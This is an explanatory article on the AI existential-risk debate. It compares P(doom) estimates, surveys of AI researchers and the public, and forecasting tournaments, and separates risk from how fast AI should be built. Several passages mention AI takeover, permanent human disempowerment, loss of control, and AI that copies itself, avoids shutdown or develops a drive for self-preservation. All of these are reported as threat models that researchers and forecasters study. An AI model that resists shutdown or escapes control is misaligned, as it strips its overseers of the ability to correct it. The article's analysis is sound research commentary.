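# Why AI pessimists and optimists disagree about how urgently to build advanced AI

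## Two questions: how dangerous advanced AI is, and how soon to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are working towards both. People who study advanced AI disagree about how likely it is to end in disaster and how soon anyone should build it. The first disagreement gets most of the attention. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), sorts the participants into "techno-optimists", who expect an explosion of wealth, "AI doomers", who expect AI to take over and probably to disempower or exterminate humanity, and a middle group, many of them economists, who think both camps exaggerate. These groups differ in what they expect from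 advanced AI, but people who expect the same outcome often disagree about how soon to build it.

Writers use the terms in this debate loosely, so a few need defining. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Growiec and Prettner use a stricter definition, under which an aligned AI has goals compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. A system that faithfully served a dictator would not meet it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A person's P(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. Published figures range from 0% to above 99%, though the people who gave them often have different events and periods in mind.

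In the debate about pace, urgency means how much someone thinks the world loses if advanced AI arrives later. Someone who expects AI to cure most cancers within a few years of its invention will think the world loses a great deal with every year of waiting, while someone who expects better spreadsheets will think it loses almost nothing. The urgency of making AI safe is a different matter, though the two are easily confused, and a person can think safety is very urgent while seeing no urgency in building. When Growiec and Prettner write of the "scale and urgency of the risks", they are asking for more safety research. In their model, a benevolent planner who cannot reduce the risk of extinction to zero may prefer never to develop the technology. That result reverses if extra wealth can keep adding to human welfare without limit, because a large enough boom then outweighs the chance of losing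 everything.

### Four positions

Combining the answers to these two questions gives four positions, each with well-known holders. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the risk is enormous, and they call for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists Yudkowsky's P(doom) as above 95%.

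The same list puts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25% and Elon Musk at 10–30%. Both men run companies that build advanced AI, and those numbers would be appalling in any other industry. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives at least a 10% chance of human extinction and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

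Many of the people in this cell would accept a slower race, though, if they could get one. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing here means controlling how fast the most capable AI develops, short of a general halt. By September, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field because they did not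 think they could safely slow down alone.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the standard example of someone who thinks the risk is low and wants to build advanced AI quickly. He is at 0% on Grey and Segerie's list and argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cost lives. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a cluster of respondents who regard AI as a controllable tool, think that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and want AGI soon or as fast as possible. President Trump is harder to place. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he has pushed back against slowing AI because China might gain an advantage, and a person could hold that view with almost any estimate of the risk.

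The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology that will take decades to spread through the economy, so they have little reason either to halt it or to race to build it.

| | Keep building, or hurry | Stop, or no hurry |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Amodei, Musk; many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who would prefer a slower pace for everyone | Yudkowsky and Soares |
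| **Low risk** | Andreessen; the "controllable tool" cluster in Field's survey | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The columns are coarse. Narayanan and Kapoor are in the same column as Yudkowsky and Soares but would agree with them on almost no policy. The label "high" is also broad, since it covers estimates of both 10% and 95%.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, separated the two questions in a survey of national security leaders. Respondents compared the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with their own threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability at or above their threshold. Two officials who agree on a 5% risk can still set different thresholds, and so disagree about urgency, because one of them thinks the country would lose far more by easing off.

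### Three kinds of optimist

"Optimist" can mean someone who thinks AI will probably be safe, someone who expects large benefits from it, or someone who thinks humanity would do well enough without it. Arguments about how soon to build advanced AI go wrong when people switch between these meanings.

In surveys, AI researchers are more hopeful than the British public about AI's benefits, but not obviously less worried about its harms. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. About 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an official survey of the British public a year earlier, the figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups differed mostly about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers expected no positive impact on people's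 lives, compared with 36% of the public. When both groups picked harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology. The answers don't fully support that conclusion, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The team also counted another 4% of answers separately under alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who classed 40.9% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Worldwide, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products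 rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while anxiety also rose, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The third kind of optimism gets less discussion and can have the opposite effect. Suppose two people agree on everything about AI. Both think that launching it today carries a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, that ten more years of safety work would cut this to 5%, and that a successful launch would end all other existential risks. They disagree only about the background risk, here meaning the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from other causes while nobody builds advanced AI.

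The first person puts background risk at 0.1% a year. Humanity then has a 99% chance of surviving the ten-year wait and a 95% chance of surviving the launch that follows, or about 94% for both. Launching today gives a 90% chance of survival, so this person should wait. The second person puts background risk at 1% a year, which lowers the chance of surviving the decade to about 90.4% and the chance of surviving both the decade and the launch to about 86%. This person should launch now. The figures are invented and count only humanity's survival, but in general a person who is more optimistic about a world without AI has more reason to delay.

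### What people say they want

Most surveys of AI researchers are about when AGI will come, but Field asked when we should build it. The four possible answers were: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that does STEM research better than the best human scientists, which is closer to what most people would call superintelligence. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, with about 36% preferring rapid development. Grey and Segerie reprint the chart of these answers next to their list of P(doom) figures.

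The groups behind that chart are too small to show what a whole profession thinks. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, but the published shares for each profession exactly fit a total of 86 answers, which would mean eight safety researchers and fourteen people from industry. The 36% would then be five enthusiasts. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

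Field's comparison of beliefs across the whole sample is more useful, and it gives some reason not to treat risk and pace as separate questions. Preferred dates correlated strongly with how seriously respondents took the risk. On a scale where 5 is strong agreement, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. A person's view of the danger clearly has a large influence on their view of the pace, but doesn't fully determine it. The safety researchers were by far the least inclined to call the risks overstated, yet their usual answer on timing was "eventually" rather than "never". Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but they agreed on very little about the date.

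In a larger survey of researchers, 40% said that companies and scientists shouldn't develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said that they should (Tech Brew, 2025). This appears to be the same survey that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. If so, at least 27% of the sample must have thought both that AI's benefits match or exceed its risks and that it shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, since only 13% fell outside the 87% who held the first view. Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were keener on speed.

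*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result is hard to compare with the earlier four in ten who opposed top speed, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. If they were comparable, the shift towards caution would be striking, since wanting a slowdown is a stronger position than opposing top speed. The combined answer "slowing or stopping" also groups Amodei's position with Yudkowsky's.

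The American public seems fairly clear on that last distinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm humans. Respondents were hopeful about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

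Five other beliefs help explain why people with the same P(doom) want different speeds. They disagree about when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will spread, and a pause today matters little to someone who expects AGI in forty years. They disagree about how many lives and how much health and economic growth would be lost with each year of delay, and about how much safer that year would make AI. They also differ over whether to count only the interests of people who are alive now or will exist anyway, or those of everyone who might ever live. Finally, they disagree about who would build the technology if one company or country stopped, a problem that *Pacing the Frontier* asks governments to solve.

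## What P(doom) measures and how far apart the estimates are

The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have coined the term P(doom) in 2009, in a comment on the forum LessWrong. In 2010, Tyler argued that an organisation raising money to save the world is a bad source for estimates of how likely the world is to end. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning of catastrophe. Much of the public first heard of it in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

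P(doom) covers extinction and comparably bad, permanent outcomes, so forecasters have to decide which outcomes count, by what date, and on what assumptions. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) lists several things people mean by the term: that AI kills us within 5–10 years, that it does so within 80–200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives, or that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. King counts about ten more meanings and thinks people who want to reduce the risk should drop the term.

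### How one set of beliefs gives many numbers

Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers does in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Others include permanent disempowerment, where people survive but no longer control their future, or the loss of most of what the future could have been worth. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* blames the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe for conflating these outcomes. Under a broad enough definition, a humanity that flourished across one galaxy but lost its chance at the rest would have suffered a catastrophe, even though most people would gladly accept that outcome.

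A person's estimate can change greatly depending on which event counts as doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%.

Forecasters also differ over whether to assume that anyone builds AGI. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, proposed splitting the number into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom if AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and thinks that, if it does, there is a 40% chance of doom soon afterwards. If AI can't cause doom without AGI, then

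P(doom by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040) × P(doom given AGI) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

A forecaster who sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2040, and a 40% chance of doom if it does, can truthfully give a P(doom) of either 40% or 20%, depending on whether the figure assumes that AGI arrives. A colleague who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 but thinks it half as dangerous will also say 20%.

Estimates also differ in what they assume people will do about the danger. Some forecasters give the risk on the present course, as a warning, while others allow for the chance that governments and companies will respond. The comment on *Taboo P(doom)* mentions another reading, in which P(doom) is the probability that we are doomed whatever anyone does. The difference between these readings hardly matters for one person's efforts, which seldom shift the odds by much, but it matters a lot for something like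 an international treaty.

To see how far these choices can move the answer, suppose the same forecaster also believes that AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and that half of all doom involves extinction. Suppose, too, that the 40% is an average of two equally likely cases: 60% if nobody does more about safety, and 20% if governments make a serious effort.

| Question | The forecaster's answer |
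|---|---|
| Doom, if AGI arrives and nobody does more about safety | 60% |
| Doom, if AGI arrives | 40% |
| Doom by 2100 | 36% |
| Doom by 2040 | 20% |
| Extinction by 2040 | 10% |

Real forecasters' estimates vary in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest estimate is 125 times the lowest for the same event. For a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert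 gave 62% by 2050.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted survey figure for P(doom) is 5%. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people and offered them payment, and 15% responded.

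Nearly all respondents answered one question on the assumption that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

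| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

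These answers are reasonably consistent, but the last row should not be higher than the second. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference in answers is smaller than the gap between the medians, because people answer in round numbers and the median moves from 5% to 10% once half the group says 10% or more. The share who said so was only four percentage points higher for the last row. But the medians for these two questions were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey, so the difference probably isn't just chance.

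Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. They also cite an experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. Graduates who first saw examples of unlikely events gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million than those who didn't.

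In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Grace (2025) doubts that AI researchers who answered 5% meant a tiny number, because someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would say 0% or 1%. That seems right, though it doesn't show that the respondents had worked out their answers carefully.

Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part, but Grace has good evidence against this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Those who had given little or no previous thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the result. But because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median, 5% may be a way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" rather than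 a carefully worked-out estimate.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that someone will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher expects. He argued that under this assumption, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

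Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question on long-run outcomes. The three questions about extinction don't contain the assumption, and their medians were at least as high, so it can't have produced the 5%. His doubt about the quality of the analysis is harder to answer, since respondents didn't have to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this doubt and says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. But she thinks they were worth collecting because they disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that governments have to rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to hurry a technology or regulate it.

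The 2023 answers are now old. Grace ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 she was still promising its results "soon" and her organisation's AI Impacts blog listed none.

### Why an open question gives a different picture

In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Alignment and control (4%) and existential risk (3%) ranked much lower.

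The total depends partly on how the answers were sorted. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports sorting most of them and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Other answers went under "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). All five categories add up to 12% at most, and less if some answers fell into more than one. That is much more than 3%, but still a small minority. Another 1% worried most that AI progress might stall.

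The two research teams criticize each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace replies that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (about 4%) were left in the final data.

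The difference between the results is easier to resolve than the disagreement between the teams. People answer an open question with the one or two worries that first come to mind. When asked for a probability, everybody gives a number, including people who would never have raised the subject.

Grace and colleagues' data show both patterns. They asked some of their respondents how much concern eleven possible AI problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because it has the wrong goals came seventh when ranked by how many people chose "extreme". Yet in the same sample, the median answer was at least 5% on every question about extinction-level outcomes. The London survey therefore doesn't show that researchers think extinction negligible, nor does the 2023 survey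 show that they are preoccupied with it.

In their open-ended answers, 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable said they worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't.

### What AI safety leaders say

People who work on these risks give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

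Almost everyone who attends such a meeting has already decided that the risk is serious. People who think the probability is one in a thousand usually work on something else. One critic also said that the organisers had drawn guests disproportionately from one circle of like-minded people. The figures are good evidence of what the leaders of this movement believe, but not of what a neutral panel would conclude after studying the subject.

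The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent thought most of the risk of full extinction came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% and permanent disempowerment much higher, but didn't think that losing power would necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% is therefore not quite a P(doom), and certainly not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

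### Individual estimates

The figures that individuals give in public have the same problem, and reporters often shorten the wording until they give only the number. The table gives recent examples, with the event as each person described it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gave his estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, October 2026). Neel Nanda gave his in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, which The Jerusalem Post covered in September 2026. The others come from two Axios articles, the one on the extinction debate and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

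| Person | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving | "about a 50% chance" | "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next decade |
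| Neel Nanda | "at least a 10% chance" | AI leads to human extinction | None given |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None given |

Only Hubinger gives a deadline. Amodei's 25% is higher than Nanda's 10%, but things could go really, really badly without human extinction, so Amodei may not be the more worried of the two. Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums, which someone who privately believed 50% could also have given. Irving's sentence in TIME doesn't make the 50% conditional on anyone building superintelligence, but a later post by Irving does. Those are very different claims to someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive this century.

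In 2024 Hinton gave a personal impression of over 50%, and then 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of other experts. Either figure could reasonably go into a list of P(doom)s, but personal impressions are better for averaging, because averaging adjusted estimates counts other experts' views twice. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

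Some of the most serious warnings include no number. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano also expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment. That prediction is conditional, so it would be hard to convert into a P(doom) without knowing how likely Christiano thinks humanity is to build superintelligence that way.

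Gowers also declines to give a number because he is "far too uncertain", but he has joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. The case for such work doesn't depend much on the initial probability of extinction. Gowers notes that if mathematicians can lower that probability by 0.1 percentage points, they will save over eight million lives in expectation.

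### What the number leaves out for someone deciding on pace

We can learn a good deal from someone's P(doom) when it is extremely high or low. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark gave over 90% and Ball gave under 0.1%. Those estimates are almost enough on their own to guess that Tegmark would be more willing to stop AI development.

We can infer much less about how fast someone wants AI to progress from a mid-range P(doom) than from a very high or very low one. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed. The typical respondent put the risk of an extinction-level outcome at 5% or 10%, yet the group was almost evenly divided between slower and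 faster progress.

P(doom) covers only bad outcomes. In one survey, 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones still gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. P(doom) also leaves out dangers other than AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert who imagined rapid AI progress gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 10% for one related to AI.

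P(doom) also averages over the dates when AGI might arrive, and a decision about pace would change those dates. Suppose one person thinks AGI carries a 20% risk whenever it comes. Another thinks the risk is 30% if it comes this decade and 10% if it comes later, and considers the two equally likely. Both have a P(doom) of 20%, but the first person thinks delay would not make AGI any safer, while the second thinks it could cut the risk from 30% to 10%.

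A probability can also express either a known risk or ignorance. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Irving similarly says that the 50% isn't a precise estimate and reflects several unresolved, fundamental debates about AI. For a single decision made today, a 50% that expresses ignorance counts the same as a 50% that expresses a known risk. They differ if the decision can wait, because more research can't improve the estimate for a fair coin but might show that a risk of unknown size is really 5% or 95%. That is a reason to wait only if the answers arrive before the decision has to be made. Irving expects these debates to stay open until it is too late to change course, and wants AI development to pause now.

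## Why informed people reach different risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice had people with opposing views on AI risk consider each other's reasons at length, and large disagreements remained both times. Differences in knowledge and unfamiliarity with the other side's best arguments therefore probably don't fully explain why P(doom) figures vary so much.

### Two attempts to bring forecasters together

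The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events. They made forecasts about catastrophic risks, including AI, and discussed them in four stages. The incentives rewarded accurate predictions and written reasons that helped other participants predict more accurately. The two groups' forecasts still differed widely at the end.

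Some of the tournament's short-term questions about AI have since been resolved. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a second-hand account from You On AI Field Guide, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then happened. Although they were chosen for their forecasting records, this is a reason to trust them less on the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about their risk estimates, because someone who misjudges when a model will pass a maths test can still be right about whether it will kill people.

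The second attempt, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it for FRI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". FRI recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk, eleven of them sceptical and eleven concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field, while the concerned group were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested some of the concerned group, and others came through the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who work on AI risk.

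For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls.

| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
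| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, while the sceptics changed theirs by 0.02 points. The arguments were not the only reason for the concerned group's change. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

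Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that people disagree because they haven't engaged with each other, which seems about right for a study of 22 people.

The study's definition of catastrophe was narrower than most people's idea of doom. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. It didn't cover a large, comfortable human population living permanently under AI control. One reader of FRI's summary commented that an extremely bad outcome seemed perhaps five times as likely as extinction. The study would greatly understate how worried people with that view are.

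The groups also differed in background. Nearly everyone on one side was a professional-standard forecaster, and everyone on the other had come through a network that takes AI risk seriously. If the two groups reason differently, we can't tell from the study whether the cause is forecasting experience, knowledge of AI or social circle. Because FRI looked for people who strongly disagreed, the gap between 0.12% and 20% isn't an estimate of how far apart informed people usually are.

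People often hold to their views in adversarial collaborations, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. All 29 had completed their projects, so the figures leave out any collaborations that were not completed.

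### The evidence each side is waiting for

Alternatively, the two groups may have expected different things from AI in the next few years. If so, their disagreement will end once they see what happens. FRI asked participants to look for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would most change their estimates for 2100.

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could, for example, copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. Theoretical arguments for AI risk hadn't persuaded the sceptics, but a demonstration would sway them somewhat. The concerned group would find a negative result reassuring, because AI would have improved for years without these abilities appearing. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between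 a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The reason is partly mathematical. People who expect a piece of evidence to lower their estimate should lower it now, so before the answer is known, the possible rises and falls have to balance. FRI gives examples of how informative the better questions were. Take a concerned person at 25% who sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring development. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%:

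0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A sceptic at 1% might likewise see a one-in-five chance of some alarming development that would raise the estimate to 3.37%. Without it, the estimate would fall to 0.41%. If each of them were surprised and ignored the other's surprise, their estimates would end up less than three percentage points apart. But each sees only a one-in-five chance of being surprised, so the most likely result is that both become slightly more confident in what they already believed.

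The two groups are also watching for different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI would be seen seeking power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' estimates, since the sceptics had never been very worried about alignment.

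Many popular topics of argument turned out to be poor cruxes, including AI's near-term effects on the economy and its progress in many specific abilities. So different expectations for the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement, at least on the questions these participants thought of in spring 2023. The fact that superforecasters underestimated AI progress therefore needn't bring the groups together. Many sceptics can accept that AI has improved much faster than they expected and still think it very unlikely to wipe out humanity this century.

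### Different expectations for the next thousand years

The two groups' long-term forecasts are closer. Both thought powerful AI would very probably arrive by 2100. FRI defined this as AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several severe harms within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

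This agreement is easy to overstate, because the question changed to cover a much longer period and to include harms far less severe than existential catastrophe. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. That is nearly twenty times the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe by then, so most of the risk they saw must have been either of less severe harms or much further away.

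The groups mainly disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrives. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to far exceed humans in everything that matters. Some of them thought this would require strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. The groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

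These forecasts rested on different ideas about which parts of history are relevant. The sceptics tended to reason that sudden extinction is unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group tended to start from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither group could show that its comparison was the right one. Humanity has never built anything more intelligent than itself, so there is no record of how often that goes badly.

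Many of the sceptics regarded their own risk estimates as worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were "too damn high". On that view, the gap between the groups matters much less for policy than for forecasting. It matters more to someone who thinks delay would mean giving up a lot, because that sacrifice could be worthwhile if the risk is 20% but not if it is 0.12%.

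### Does knowing about AI safety make people worry?

In Field's survey of AI experts, the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% of the sample, and 70% of the academics, had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. This is the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (According to the paper's summary, only 21% of experts had heard of the idea, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) A third of respondents had either never heard of the alignment problem itself or only heard of it.

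Field contrasts people who see AI as a "controllable tool" with people who see it as an "uncontrollable agent." The first group expects AI to have no goals or drives of its own and thinks we can switch it off if it misbehaves. The second thinks of advanced AI as more like a new species, expects it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wants researchers to worry about catastrophe. The analysis looked at which beliefs tend to go together, so it doesn't show that every expert belongs to one camp, and many could hold some beliefs from each.

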